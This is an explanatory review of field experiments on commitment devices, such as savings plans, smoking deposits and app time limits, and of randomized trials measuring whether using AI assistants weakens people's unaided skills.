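A device can raise the average outcome while leaving most of the people who accept it worse off. In John's savings trial, mentioned earlier for its high default rate, 913 people in low-income areas of the Philippines drew up a savings plan with a marketer. Half could then open an account that committed them to regular deposits, with a penalty they chose themselves. By the date they had set for their goal, about 130 days later on average, people offered the account had saved 429 pesos more than the control group, which had saved 27.

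Of every hundred people offered the account, 73 declined it, about 12 completed their plan and about 15 defaulted. The defaulters lost between 150 and 300 pesos, roughly a day's wage. Few had saved much before defaulting, because more than half stopped right after the opening deposit.

Most clients either stopped immediately or finished, which bad luck doesn't explain well, because illness or lost income would have interrupted plans at all stages. John's preferred explanation is that people chose penalties too small to hold them to the plan, as Heidhues and Kőszegi's model predicts. Some may also have agreed mainly because a persuasive marketer was at the door.

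John also compares how often people follow through in other trials:

| Commitment | Take-up | Followed through, among those who accepted | Cost of failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked savings account (Ashraf and colleagues) | 28% | 50% made any further deposit; 10% of those with a target amount reached it within a year | Savings stay locked |
| Savings plan with regular deposits (John) | 27% | 45% completed it | 150–300 pesos |
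| Deposit forfeited by smokers (Giné and colleagues) | 11% | 34% passed at six months | The deposit |
| Gym pledge (Royer and colleagues) | 12% | 63% kept it | $58 on average |
| Prepaid doctor visits for high blood pressure | 14% | 34% attended at least one | 90–135 rupees |
| Payment that depends on a sobriety test | 49% if free, 32% if costly | 63% passed | 30–60 rupees a day |
| Commercial bets on losing weight | Not measured | 20% won | $143 on average |

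Missing the target isn't always a loss. Some smokers who forfeited their deposits said they had spent less on cigarettes in the meantime. Those who failed had also staked less, with an average balance of 277 pesos against 1,080 for those who passed. Ashraf and colleagues call the welfare effect of their account ambiguous even for people who saved more, because they also lost access to money they might have needed.

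### Do people know what they need?

The case for voluntary devices is based on the assumption that the people who accept them are the ones who need them. The locked-account offer provides some support for this. In the survey before the offer, some women were impatient about money now but patient about the same choice six months ahead, as present bias predicts. These women were about 16 percentage points more likely than other women to open the account, though the estimate is imprecise. There was little difference among men.

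By contrast, John found that present bias alone did not predict who accepted the account, but it did predict who defaulted. Clients who seemed more aware of their own bias were less likely to accept, but those who accepted chose higher penalties and defaulted less. The more aware clients who refused may have recognized that the account was a weak commitment device.

In some settings, the people who want commitment devices seem to need them least. Ek and Samahita (2022) point out in *Pessimism and Overcommitment* that frequent gym users were the most interested in Royer and colleagues' contract. They also cite research by Carrera and colleagues as a sign that mistakes may drive some of this demand.

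Small changes in the offer also affect demand more than they should if people know what they want. When Robinson and colleagues enrolled pupils automatically and let them leave, more than half stayed, whereas only about a third had signed up by choice. In the deadline replication, people who came on a Friday set their first deadline an average of 12.6 days before the end, compared with 4.7 days for people who came on a Tuesday, although the staff and procedures were the same.

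Ek and Samahita tested whether people pay for commitment they don't need. Participants spent 15 minutes copying blurry Greek characters at 50 cents per correct line, then repeated the task with YouTube videos popping up between lines. Before the second round, they could bid up to a dollar to remove the videos. A higher bid raised the chance of removal, but only to a maximum of 50 percent, so 94 percent of participants still faced the videos. The researchers could then compare the bids with what the distraction had cost participants.

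About 40 percent of participants bid more than zero. Based on lost earnings alone, 19 percent of those who faced the videos had bid too much and 48 percent too little. When the effort of resisting the videos is also counted, 17 percent had bid too much and 24 percent too little. People who overbid had expected the videos to slow them down more than the videos actually did.

Participants lost nearly five times as much money by bidding too little as by bidding too much, not counting the effort of resisting temptation. The balance also depends on the setting. In an earlier laboratory version with 289 Czech students, where the temptation was a button that gave internet access, Ek and Samahita (2019) found that 23 percent overestimated their need for commitment and fewer than 5 percent underestimated it.

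Demand for a commitment device can be higher or lower than the need for it. A trial period without the device would help people judge whether they need it, since they could compare their predictions with what they actually did.

### Why people accept rules they would not buy

*Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium* (Laibson 2018) finds very few commitment devices outside economists' experiments, although one would expect a large market for them if present bias is common. The few that exist include website blockers and alarm clocks that jump off the nightstand. Even in experiments, people who accept a device will rarely pay for it.

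Yet the same people spend their days under restrictions. Employers set working hours, interim deadlines and progress reports, while colleges set quizzes and attendance rules and sometimes ban laptops from class. Laibson calls this private paternalism, meaning that a private institution advances people's interests by limiting their freedom. Institutions hardly mention these restrictions when they recruit, and colleges advertise climbing walls and famous graduates instead.

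The value people place on flexibility, discussed in the previous section, explains part of the low demand. Laibson attributes the rest to people judging institutions by how others have fared in them, without needing to understand why. In his model, a worker who puts in effort e loses e²/2 in utility now and gains e in the next period. With a β of 0.6, she values that gain at 0.6e when the time comes to work, so she chooses an effort of 0.6. From a long-run point of view, that is worth 0.6 − 0.18 = 0.42. If an employer's rules hold her to an effort of 1, which she would choose in advance, she gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

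A naive worker expects to choose an effort of 1 without any rules, so she sees no benefit in supervision and wouldn't pay for it. But if she compares what people earned and how satisfied they were at the two workplaces, she finds that the stricter one scores higher, at 0.5 against 0.42, and takes the job there. Employers that compete for workers therefore have a reason to adopt such rules but not to advertise them.

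This is a theory with suggestive examples, and present bias isn't needed to explain why a firm supervises its staff. Employers also gain from hard work, and students put up with attendance rules because they want the degree. Accepting a restriction as part of a package doesn't show that the restriction helps. The mechanism also requires a visible record of how earlier workers or students did, and an institution with some power over them. Laibson expects it to fail in the household, where nobody sets the rules. Many students do their homework at home with an AI assistant.

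### From a bank balance to a skill

Most of these trials measured outcomes that were easy to check. A bank has records of its clients' balances, and a test strip detects nicotine in minutes. Unaided performance is harder to check, so a contract would usually have to target something easier to observe, such as hours without the assistant. People can meet that target without learning anything, since a student who blocks her assistant may just do fewer exercises. The locked savings accounts had the same weakness, because many clients left their money in the account but never added to it.

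A contract could instead depend on a test of the skill itself, like the nicotine test in the smokers' contract. The student might stake $50 on passing a supervised programming test without AI. This would reward any kind of practice. But a student who practices every week may still fail a hard test and lose her money, whereas a smoker who stops completely can be almost sure of passing the nicotine test.

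The delay is also longer. John's savers were a few months from money for school fees or house repairs, and they could watch the balance grow. It may be years before a programmer needs to work without AI, and they may see no sign of progress until then. The German study agreement is the most encouraging precedent, because its effects lasted through a whole degree. But the students had exams to pass every semester and received up to 14 letters. The agreement helped more students finish, and finish sooner, but their final grades were no better than the control group's, so there is no sign in the grades that they learned the material better.

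## Field experiments on limiting phones, games and social media

Experiments on limiting phones, games and social media are the nearest tested equivalent of a limit on AI, because a student can open Instagram as easily as an AI assistant on the laptop she is using to write an essay. A saver, by contrast, has to go to the bank to break into an account. Software usually enforces the commitment in these experiments and also records what people do, so researchers rely less on people's memory of how they spent their time.

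### Daily limits and a temporary payment

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports an experiment with about 2,000 US adults with Android phones. The researchers recruited them in spring 2020 through Facebook and Instagram ads that didn't mention phone use. Participants installed an app that recorded what was on their screen. The researchers focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which people find especially tempting. Participants averaged 153 minutes a day on these.

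About 60 percent of the participants, chosen at random, could set a daily time limit for each app on their phone. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, so nobody could raise that day's limit. When the time ran out, the app closed, and most people could get more time only after a wait, if at all. Over 12 weeks, people who could set limits used the six apps for 22 minutes a day less than the other participants, a reduction of 16 percent.

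For three weeks, the researchers also offered a randomly chosen quarter of the participants $2.50 for each hour by which they reduced their use. These participants cut their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent. In the three weeks after the payments ended, they still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the following three weeks for 12 minutes a day less.

People were far more likely to use the limits than to take up the contracts on saving, smoking and exercise. Before the experiment, only 23 percent of participants said they were moderately or very interested in limiting their apps. Yet 89 percent of those with the feature set a limit at some point that was low enough to restrict their usual use, and 78 percent still had one in the last three weeks. On average, they would give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks, although about 42 percent would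 give up nothing.

How the researchers offered the limits probably explains part of this. In surveys, they asked people how long they wanted to spend on each app, then encouraged them to set limits to match. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) point out in *Digital addiction*, a later brief for policymakers, that phones and major platforms already have similar tools, but people rarely use them, partly because the tools are hard to find in settings menus.

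The participants were not representative of US adults, and the experiment began early in the pandemic, when many people had more free time. Allcott and colleagues also dropped nearly half of those who completed the first survey, for reasons such as incompatible phones, missing data and unanswered text messages. The people who remained were probably more cooperative than most people.

### Separating habit from self-control

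Allcott and colleagues used the payment to measure habit and the limits to measure self-control. An app is habit-forming if using it today makes people want it more tomorrow. People did not go back to their old use as soon as the payments stopped, as they would have without any habit. The limits offered no reward, so people who set one probably expected to lapse without it.

Participants in the control group also underestimated their future use, by about 6 minutes a day on average, even though the surveys had just reminded them of their recent use. This suggests that people are slightly naive about their self-control.

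To combine habit and self-control, the economists use a model in which past use builds up a stock of habit:

next period's stock = ρ × (current stock + current use)

ρ (rho) lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value means that the habit fades more slowly. A larger stock makes further use more attractive. At the moment of use, temptation adds value to each minute that people did not count when they planned ahead. Removing temptation therefore makes people use the apps less now and want them less later. The first effect is the 22 minutes that the limits saved. Once habits have adjusted, the model predicts a reduction of 48 minutes a day, or 31 percent of all use.

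The measured effect of the limits instead shrank slightly, to 19 minutes a day in the last week, perhaps because people lost some motivation. The 48 minutes is therefore the model's prediction of how much daily use would fall without self-control problems, and it is more than twice the reduction the limits achieved. The predicted reduction is less than 10 minutes for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent.

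People understood that their use was habit-forming but hardly acted on that knowledge. They correctly predicted that the payments would have a lasting effect. The researchers announced the payments three weeks ahead, so people could have made the later reduction easier by cutting back early. In those three weeks, however, they reduced their use by only about 5 minutes a day, 12 percent of what the model predicts for someone who takes habit fully into account. People may likewise keep relying on an AI assistant even though they know it will make the next task harder to do alone.

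### Effects on play and study

Acland and Chow (2018), in *Self-control and demand for commitment in online game playing*, offered players of an online game a way to limit their own play. About 25 percent used it, and they had previously played longer and more often than the rest. The offer made sessions 2.8 percent shorter and 6.1 percent less frequent, but people kept playing for 5.5 percent more weeks. If these averages can be multiplied, total play fell by about 4 percent.

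Acland and Chow think the limits may have made the game more rewarding, which would explain why players stayed longer. If so, a company can gain from helping customers limit their use. At least where customers pay by the month, this is some reason to doubt Chalkidis and Søgaard's view that sellers of AI assistants have no apparent incentive to encourage people to disengage.

Less distraction doesn't necessarily lead to more learning. *From Distraction to Dedication* (Aksoy, Lusher and Carrell, 2025) studied Pocket Points, an app that gives students points for keeping their phones locked in class. Students can exchange the points for shop discounts and unlock their phones at any time, so the app combines a small reward with a soft commitment. In autumn 2017, the researchers asked roughly half of 1,000 undergraduates at Texas A&M University to download the app. Just over half of those asked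 used it.

These students reported less distraction in class and more satisfaction with their academic performance, and they seem to have attended more classes. But they also spent less time studying, particularly on campus, perhaps because they felt they had learned enough in class. In a 2023 draft, Aksoy and colleagues estimated that grades rose by 0.05 to 0.07 points on a four-point scale, which could be due to chance. The gain was slightly larger and clearer in courses that students passed, but leaving out failed courses can distort the comparison if the app affected who failed.

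The evidence on focus comes from a survey at the end of the semester. The students knew that the researchers had wanted them to try an app for staying off their phones, which may have influenced their answers. Students who had said that their phones distracted them were no more likely than others to use the app, and impatient students were less likely to. So, unlike the game's limits, the app did not mainly attract the people who seemed to need it.

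An online course provides stronger evidence that a commitment device can help students. Patterson (2018), in *Can behavioral tools improve online student outcomes?*, worked with 657 students on a free nine-week statistics course from Stanford University. All of them installed software that tracked their computer use, and three randomly chosen groups also got a tool for managing their time. Patterson reports these differences from the control group in the 2015 version of the paper:

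| Tool | How it worked | Course completion | Course grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment device | Blocked distracting websites once students passed a daily limit they had set in advance | +11 percentage points | +0.29 SD |
| Alert | Appeared after each half hour on distracting websites, with a link to the course | +1 point | +0.01 SD |
| Distraction blocker | Offered to block distracting websites for up to an hour when students opened the course page | +1 point | +0.10 SD |

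Only the effects of the commitment device were statistically significant. Students who had it were 40 percent more likely to complete the course and spent about 24 percent more time on it. The estimated increase in completion was 11 percentage points with a standard error of 5, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger. Their higher grades may mostly reflect that more of them kept going, because unsubmitted homework earned nothing.

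Present bias could explain why the commitment device did better than the blocker. Students set the device's limit in advance, whereas with the blocker they had to choose whether to give up distractions immediately, and they were offered that choice only after opening the course page. On average, they saw the offer about nine times and accepted it about twice.

It is less clear that the blocking itself helped. The average limit was 2.7 hours a day, and students exceeded it only about four times during the course. On days when the software was running, they spent 0.90 hours on unproductive activities, compared with 0.94 in the control group. They were also emailed their limit every morning and asked whether they wanted to change it. Patterson acknowledges that these emails may have kept the course in their minds. The successful study agreement in Germany also came with regular letters, so in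 both cases the repeated contact may have mattered as much as the commitment.

### How strict a software limit should be

People dismiss weak limits and abandon strict ones, so designers have to decide how easy a limit should be to lift. A review of 367 self-control tools, cited by Lukoff and colleagues, shows how developers have approached this. About 60 percent of the tools in Google's app store blocked apps. About half of those for the Chrome browser hid distracting features, such as Facebook's news feed, and left the rest of the site usable.

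Researchers have also built tools with intermediate amounts of friction. One makes users type digits before they can open a distracting app, and another locks them out for longer each time they exceed their goal. More friction generally reduces screen time more, but people don't stick with it. Users of HabitLab, a research tool, tended to start with harder settings and gradually move to easier ones.

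Kovacs, Wu and Bernstein (2021) let people weaken such a tool and choose how long the change would last. Most often, people turned it off for the current visit but asked for it to run again on the next one. They did this repeatedly, each time planning to resist on the next visit, as present bias predicts.

In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, people also weakened their limits by asking for more time when they reached them. If they had kept strictly to the limits they set, they would have cut their original use by about 53 minutes a day. They cut only 22 minutes, mainly because of these extensions.

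A waiting period might be a good compromise. Allcott and colleagues randomly assigned people to wait 0, 2, 5 or 20 minutes for extra time, or to get no extra time at all. If temptation fades within minutes, someone who still wants the app after the wait is more likely to have a good reason. The economists are still comparing these groups and call the right amount of friction an open question. Only about 4 percent of people with the feature switched their limits off for good, so such limits don't seem to drive many people away, although the researchers also paid participants to keep the app installed.

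Generous limits may increase use. Techno Sapiens' *Are screen time limits backfiring?* describes several short experiments in which people who set themselves a time limit spent longer on an app than people without one. The exception was very low limits, as people who chose a limit of 10 to 40 seconds in a five-minute task spent less time. Perhaps people treat a generous limit as an allowance to use up. However, Allcott and colleagues found that limits reduced use over three months among people using their own phones in daily life.

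Lukoff and colleagues tried changing what an app shows instead of limiting how long people can use it. Their app, SwitchTube, plays YouTube videos in two modes. Explore shows recommendations and starts the next video automatically, while Focus opens with a search box and hides most distractions. Forty-six people who wanted to change their YouTube habits used each mode for a week, then could switch between them for a third week.

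People felt more in control with Focus or with the switch than with Explore. During the week with the switch, they changed modes a median of 8.5 times, often searching for a video in Focus and then looking at related ones in Explore. So the benefit remained even though people could leave Focus with one tap. However, the trial was small, and the week with the switch always came last. The researchers had also made Explore artificially distracting by adding the word "viral" to every search.

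### How far the comparison with AI holds

Even for YouTube, time was a poor measure of bad use. SwitchTube's users spent a median of 145 minutes a week in Focus mode and 117 in Explore mode, partly because they watched more of each video when they had looked for it themselves. Lukoff and colleagues also asked 606 YouTube users what they wanted to change. About half of the users' goals were about what they watched, and 37 percent were about spending less time. The tools built into phones address only about 40 percent of these goals.

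Time is probably a worse measure for AI. The programming student can paste in her whole assignment and get a solution within a minute, whereas a conversation about why her code fails might take half an hour. A ten-minute daily limit would cut that conversation short but still let her paste in the assignment. A mode that explains but doesn't write code would fit her aim better. It might need a stricter lock than SwitchTube had, because switching modes would get her a finished assignment rather than just another video.

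People would also lose more by cutting back on AI than on social media. Allcott and colleagues' participants gave up almost an hour a day of social media and browsing for $2.50 an hour, so they didn't value much of that time highly. An assistant that saves an hour of work is worth far more to most people, and their employer may expect them to use it. A payment or penalty would have to be much larger to get them to use it less.

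Demand for limits on AI assistants may also be lower. The average participant wanted to spend 22 percent less time on Facebook but did not want to change their use of email, news or maps, even though map apps have left many people less able to navigate on their own. If people want to limit apps that waste their time more than apps that weaken a skill, the 89 percent take-up in this experiment is a poor guide to how many would limit an AI assistant.

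Waiting periods would also work differently for AI assistants than for social media. The urge to check Instagram may pass in 20 minutes, but an assignment due at midnight is more urgent after a 20-minute wait. A delay could still help a student who kept working on the problem while she waited, because she would get extra practice even if she was just as tempted to use the assistant when it became available.

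More encouragingly, people still kept about a fifth of their original reduction in use three to six weeks after the temporary payment ended, although they had gained only a weaker habit. Someone who works without AI for a while may also get better at the task, which would make it easier to keep working without AI. The effect of a temporary incentive might therefore last longer for AI than for social media, if the incentive runs long enough for people to build some skill.

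Substitution is likely to be a bigger problem. In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, roughly half the time that the limits saved on the six apps went to other apps on the same phone. People with limits also reported using the six apps about 4 minutes more a day on other devices, though that estimate is uncertain. Yet social media apps are imperfect substitutes for one another, since someone who leaves Instagram can't follow the same friends elsewhere. AI assistants can replace one another much more easily, and many search engines and code editors now include one.

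The payment did not detectably increase the use of other phone apps, and Allcott and colleagues leave the reason to future research. A student could similarly stake money on working without any AI, but an app on her phone could not check what she does on other devices.

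## Experiments on what people can do after the AI is taken away

A limit on AI use is worth its inconvenience only if using AI leaves people less able to work without it. The most direct evidence comes from trials in which researchers randomly assign some participants to use an AI, let everyone study or practice, and then test them all unaided. In some trials, the people who had used AI did clearly worse than the rest, and in others they did better.

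Most of these experiments concern never-skilling, because the participants are learning something new. Evidence on deskilling comes mostly from observational studies, such as one of doctors who perform colonoscopies.

### Trials in which people learned less

Bastani and colleagues (2025) had Turkish high-school students practice mathematics with plain GPT-4, with a version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions, or with no AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) summarizes the results. Students with plain GPT-4 did 48 percent better on the practice problems than students without AI, but scored 17 percent lower on the exam that followed. Students with the hint version did 127 percent better in practice and scored about the same on the exam as students without AI.

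The 17 percent loss is relative to the control group's score, so it sounds bigger than it is. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) puts the loss at 0.19 SD, or about 5 points on a 100-point exam.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports the Anthropic trial of 52 software engineers described earlier. The engineers knew Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at the same time. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and the assistant could write correct code for both. Immediately afterwards, they took a quiz that covered concepts, reading code and finding errors, but not writing code. Those who had used AI scored 17 percentage points lower, or 0.74 SD, nearly four times the loss in Turkey.

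Shen and Tamkin think the unaided engineers learned more because they ran into errors and had to resolve them. Participants were told to finish as fast as they could, which makes handing work to the AI more attractive and may have widened the gap. With so few participants, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 SD.

Liu and colleagues found that people did worse on their own after only 10 to 15 minutes with an AI. They recruited 1,222 people online for three experiments, each ending with three problems to solve without the AI. In the first experiment, on fractions, the AI group solved 57 percent of these problems and the control group 74 percent, a difference of 0.45 SD. In the third, on reading comprehension, the AI group solved 76 percent and the control group 89 percent, a difference of 0.42 SD.

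The larger fraction experiment, which found a gap of 0.20 SD, is more reliable than the first. In the first, the researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three practice problems, but anyone with the AI could solve three by copying its answers. This rule removed 43 of 163 people from the control group and only 6 of 191 from the AI group, so more weak participants probably stayed in the AI group.

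Some of the loss reflects reduced effort. Liu and colleagues counted skipped problems as wrong, and in all three experiments the difference in skipping was about half as large as the difference in correct answers. Some people who skipped a problem would have gotten it wrong anyway. But participants' pay didn't depend on getting answers right, so the gap might be smaller on an exam with something at stake.

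The researchers gave the assistant in the fraction experiments the solution to each problem, so anyone who typed "answer?" could get a correct reply at once. Current assistants can add fractions without being given the answer, so this doesn't make the setting much less realistic. But because the replies were correct, participants had no reason to check them, and checking might have taught them something. The results may not carry over to harder tasks on which an AI makes mistakes, or to a tutor that makes people try first.

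Access to correct answers can't explain the gap, because people in the control group also saw the solution whenever they got a problem wrong. The gap is probably because many people in the AI group didn't try to solve the problems themselves. One of the three test problems was a repeat from the practice round. The control group had tried it themselves, while many people with the AI had probably copied the answer.

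Barcaui, in *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* (2025), waited much longer before testing people. In this trial, 120 business undergraduates studied topics in AI with ChatGPT or by conventional methods, then took a surprise test 45 days later. The ChatGPT group got 57.5 percent right and the others 68.5 percent, a gap of 0.68 SD. Judging from the reported statistics, only about 85 of the 120 appear to have taken the test. If weaker students were more likely to drop out of one group than the other, the comparison is misleading.

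According to Contractor and Reyes, Strömberg and colleagues (2026) found that AI raised students' homework scores but lowered their exam performance. The drop in exam performance was concentrated among students who finished their homework unusually quickly and scored highly on it, which suggests they had let AI do it for them.

### Trials in which people learned more

Contractor and Reyes found the opposite with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College, a selective US college. Each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words on the topic. The researchers let roughly half of the students use AI and gave them ChatGPT accounts. Everyone then took a five-question test without AI. About a week later, the students came back and, without having been told to expect a test, answered ten new questions and wrote a second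 essay, again without AI.

The control group got 56 percent of the first test right, and access to AI added 6.7 percentage points, or 0.27 SD. A week later, on a longer test, the difference was 5.1 points, about three quarters of the original gain. This was still 0.27 SD because scores on the longer test were less spread out. The two tests had different questions, so neither figure measures exactly how much students forgot. A third of the students with access never used the account, so the effect on those who did was probably larger, around 0.4 SD.

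Cheating may account for some of the immediate gain, since students in the AI group were more likely to break the rules during the first test. Contractor and Reyes estimate that it explains at most about a third of the difference. In the later essays, graders found the AI group's writing clearer and more relevant to the question, but the improvement in overall quality, 0.20 standard deviations, could be due to chance.

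Contractor and Reyes compared their result with 22 estimates from 13 other randomized trials with students. Sixteen of the 22 are positive. Of the six negative ones, only the estimate for plain GPT-4 in Turkey is more than 0.1 SD below zero. The average gain across the 22 estimates and four from their own study is 0.18 SD.

That average is probably somewhat too favorable as a guide to AI use in general. It leaves out professionals and adults recruited online, so it excludes the losses found by Shen and Tamkin and by Liu and colleagues. It also leaves out Barcaui's trial, which appears to meet the criteria. Including that result with the weight of a typical estimate would lower the average to about 0.15 SD. One of Contractor and Reyes's own four estimates comes from the first essay, which students wrote with the AI still available, but removing that estimate would hardly change the average.

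Selective publication may also exaggerate the gains. Several of the largest come from trials with fewer than 200 medical, dental or engineering students, and small trials are more likely to be published when their results are striking. Fan cites an analysis of AI in mathematics education that found substantial publication bias, and a review of 56 studies, only 21 percent of which had enough participants to meet minimum standards.

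However, larger trials in ordinary classrooms have also found gains. In Sierra Leone, a team working on Google's Gemini assigned 48 mathematics classes either to use its Guided Learning feature in half of their weekly lessons or to continue as usual. After eight weeks, the classes that used AI scored 0.26 standard deviations higher on a test taken without it.

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of AI tools that university instructors designed themselves. It covered 7,200 students, mostly in applied subjects such as statistics and data analysis. The researchers randomly chose which classes got the tools at once and which waited a term, then compared results on exams taken without AI, mainly supervised ones on paper. The tools raised scores by 0.32 SD in the analysis of individual students and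 0.26 SD in the analysis of whole classes. Both estimates are imprecise, and the second could be as low as 0.02 or as high as 0.51.

Students in the waiting classes could presumably use ChatGPT on their own, so this wasn't strictly a comparison of AI with no AI. The gain is what a tool designed by their own instructor added to whatever students were already doing. Most of the instructors chose to make students attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before they got an answer.

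*StudentBench* (2026) compared students who had an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor while preparing for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school. The AI tutors planned the lessons and wrote the practice problems themselves, and students learned as much from them as from the human tutors.

The main results look like this on a common scale, where a minus sign means that people who had used AI did worse:

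| Trial | Participants | Unaided test | Effect of AI access (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, plain GPT-4 | Turkish high-school students | After practice | −0.19 |
| Bastani and colleagues, hint version | Turkish high-school students | After practice | −0.01 |
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 software engineers | At once | −0.74 |
| Liu and colleagues, second fraction experiment | 585 adults | At once | −0.20 |
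| Liu and colleagues, reading | 168 adults | At once | −0.42 |
| Barcaui | About 85 undergraduates | After 45 days | −0.68 |
| Contractor and Reyes | 211 undergraduates | At once, and after a week | +0.27 both times |
| Gemini in Sierra Leone | 1,763 pupils | After eight weeks | +0.26 |
| Li, Bray and colleagues | 7,200 university students | Course exams | +0.26 to +0.32 |

### Asking for answers or for explanations

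Researchers often attribute the disagreement to differences in how people use the AI. Someone who asks for the answer may learn nothing from it, because they skip the task that someone who asks for an explanation still has to do.

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of their participants and sorted the engineers who had AI into six patterns of use. Average quiz scores were between 65 and 86 percent in three of the patterns and between 24 and 39 percent in the other three. The best scores came from people who had the AI write the code and then made sure they understood it. Those who handed the whole task to the AI finished fastest, in about 20 minutes, and averaged 39 percent. But relying on the AI didn't always save time, as the pattern with the lowest score was also the slowest. Only about 26 engineers had the AI, so each pattern describes just a few people.

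*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) reports a study using puzzles from the board games Connect Four and Othello. Adults worked on one puzzle with a chat assistant, then on similar puzzles alone. People who thought aloud to the assistant tended to do better afterwards (a correlation of 0.36), and people who asked it for the solution tended to do worse (−0.22). The researchers gave the assistant the best next move so that its advice would be equally sound for everyone.

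But people in these studies chose how to use the AI, and those who ask for explanations may simply be abler or keener. The second fraction experiment shows how serious this problem can be. Participants reported how they had mainly used the assistant:

| Main use of the AI | Share of the AI group | Final problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Getting answers | 61% | 65% |
| Hints or clarification | 27% | 76% |
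| Not used | 12% | 89% |
| Control group, no AI available | – | 77% |

People who had the AI but didn't use it solved 12 percentage points more of the problems than the control group. The AI can hardly have taught them anything, so most of that difference must come from existing differences between the groups, or from chance. The gap between the control group and the people who asked the AI for answers was just as large. The groups had done about equally well on a pretest, but it consisted of three easy fraction problems, which can't rule out differences in ability or motivation.

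Contractor and Reyes's evidence is weaker than their summary implies. They used another AI model to read the ChatGPT conversations and separate students who worked with ChatGPT from students who had it do the work. Students who had it do the work wrote essays that were 0.54 SD better while they had access, but that advantage had vanished a week later. On the later knowledge test, they still scored an estimated 0.19 SD above the control group, compared with 0.29 SD for students who had mainly asked for explanations. Neither figure is statistically significant at the 5 percent level, and the difference between them could easily be due to chance. These results give no sign that asking for finished text left students knowing less than they would have without AI.

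Fan reviewed this literature and found three studies that randomized the interface and none that randomized how people used it. It is therefore plausible, but not yet established, that how people use the AI affects how much they learn. This matters for rules like the programming student's promise to ask for explanations instead of corrected code. If good learners are simply more likely to ask for explanations, making everyone else ask for them may achieve little, since a person can skim an explanation as passively as an answer.

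### When researchers choose the kind of help

Trials that randomize what the AI offers avoid self-selection. The Turkish trial is the best-known example. Giving students hints instead of solutions appears to have prevented most of the loss in their performance once the AI was taken away. These students did far better during practice than those who practiced without AI, but were no better at mathematics afterward. Part of the benefit may have come from the teachers' contribution to the hints rather than from withholding solutions.

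Other trials of guided help had mixed results. Contractor and Reyes describe one with 95 undergraduates reviewing construction engineering. Students who had a structured method for questioning the AI gained 0.86 SD over those who had only lecture slides, while students who used the AI without guidance gained 0.09 SD. But in a trial with programming students in Munich, neither a specially designed tutor nor ordinary ChatGPT detectably affected what students knew afterwards, although both helped them during the exercise.

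Smaller hints may be worse than fuller ones. In *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), 132 adults solved puzzles that required working out the order of six objects. One group could ask a simulated AI, once per puzzle and for a small deduction in points, to reveal the positions of three objects. A second group could ask for only one position, and a third had no AI. When everyone later worked alone, the group offered three positions did about as well as the group without AI. The group offered one position did somewhat worse, though this could be due to chance. A single position may have interrupted people's own reasoning without telling them enough to see how the puzzle worked.

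Heavy use was also associated with lower scores. People who had asked for help on more than 40 percent of the puzzles later placed an average of 4.2 of the six objects correctly, compared with 5.0 for people with similar starting scores who had never asked. Light users did at least as well as similar people who had never asked. But people again chose how much help to ask for, and someone who was tired or bored might both ask for more help and learn less.

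Help may be more useful after a mistake than before an attempt. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) added an AI tutor to a mathematics practice program and found that students who had made a mistake were more likely to get their next attempt right. The gains on a later test were small and only marginally significant. Fan describes a larger gain in a trial where 968 people practiced responding with empathy. An AI assessed their attempts and guided them but didn't do the exercise for them, and their skills improved by 0.98 SD.

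These trials give designers of commitment devices a reason to distinguish between kinds of restrictions on help. A lock that makes an assistant less informative may just make it less useful. Requiring people to produce something of their own first seems more promising, though the trials don't isolate the effect of that requirement.

### What the AI took over

The task may explain more of the disagreement than the style of use. In the fraction and programming trials, the AI could do what the later test measured, or something very close to it. In Contractor and Reyes's trial, the main test covered facts and concepts, while the AI could do much of the writing. Students with AI spent about a tenth less of their time on writing and about a tenth more on reading and searching for information, so in effect they had more time to study for the test.

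If this is right, a sensible limit depends on which skill someone wants to keep. Letting an AI tidy a lab report may help a student learn more biology but hurt one who wants to become a better writer. The later essays complicate this account, since the students who had used AI wrote more clearly a week afterwards. But one short session is weak evidence of what happens to someone who stops drafting altogether.

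Study time is another likely reason for the difference. Contractor and Reyes's students sat in a supervised room with their phones put away and little else to do. They spent nearly all of the 35 minutes on the task whether or not they had AI. At home, many people would use the AI to finish early. Contractor and Reyes don't conclude that wider use of AI will raise learning overall, since students might learn more per hour but study for fewer hours. Barcaui's students organized their own study with little guidance, which may be one reason they fared so much worse.

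This suggests a commitment device that none of these trials tested. A student could commit to a fixed amount of study time, as the learners in India did when they booked two-hour windows for their online course, and still use the AI for explanations. She would give up only the option of stopping early. This would work badly for a skill such as debugging, because the AI can do the practice for her and she would learn little from watching it for two hours.

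Neither the length of exposure nor the delay before the test neatly separates the trials that found losses from those that found gains. Losses appear after 15 minutes and in ordinary coursework, while gains appear after 35 minutes and over whole courses. Barcaui found a large loss after 45 days, but Contractor and Reyes's gain lasted a week, and they cite two other trials with gains on delayed tests. In one of these, which studied 69 children and teenagers learning to program, those who had used AI did no better on an immediate test but were perhaps 0.41 SD ahead a week later. Very few trials have longer follow-ups that could help settle the matter.

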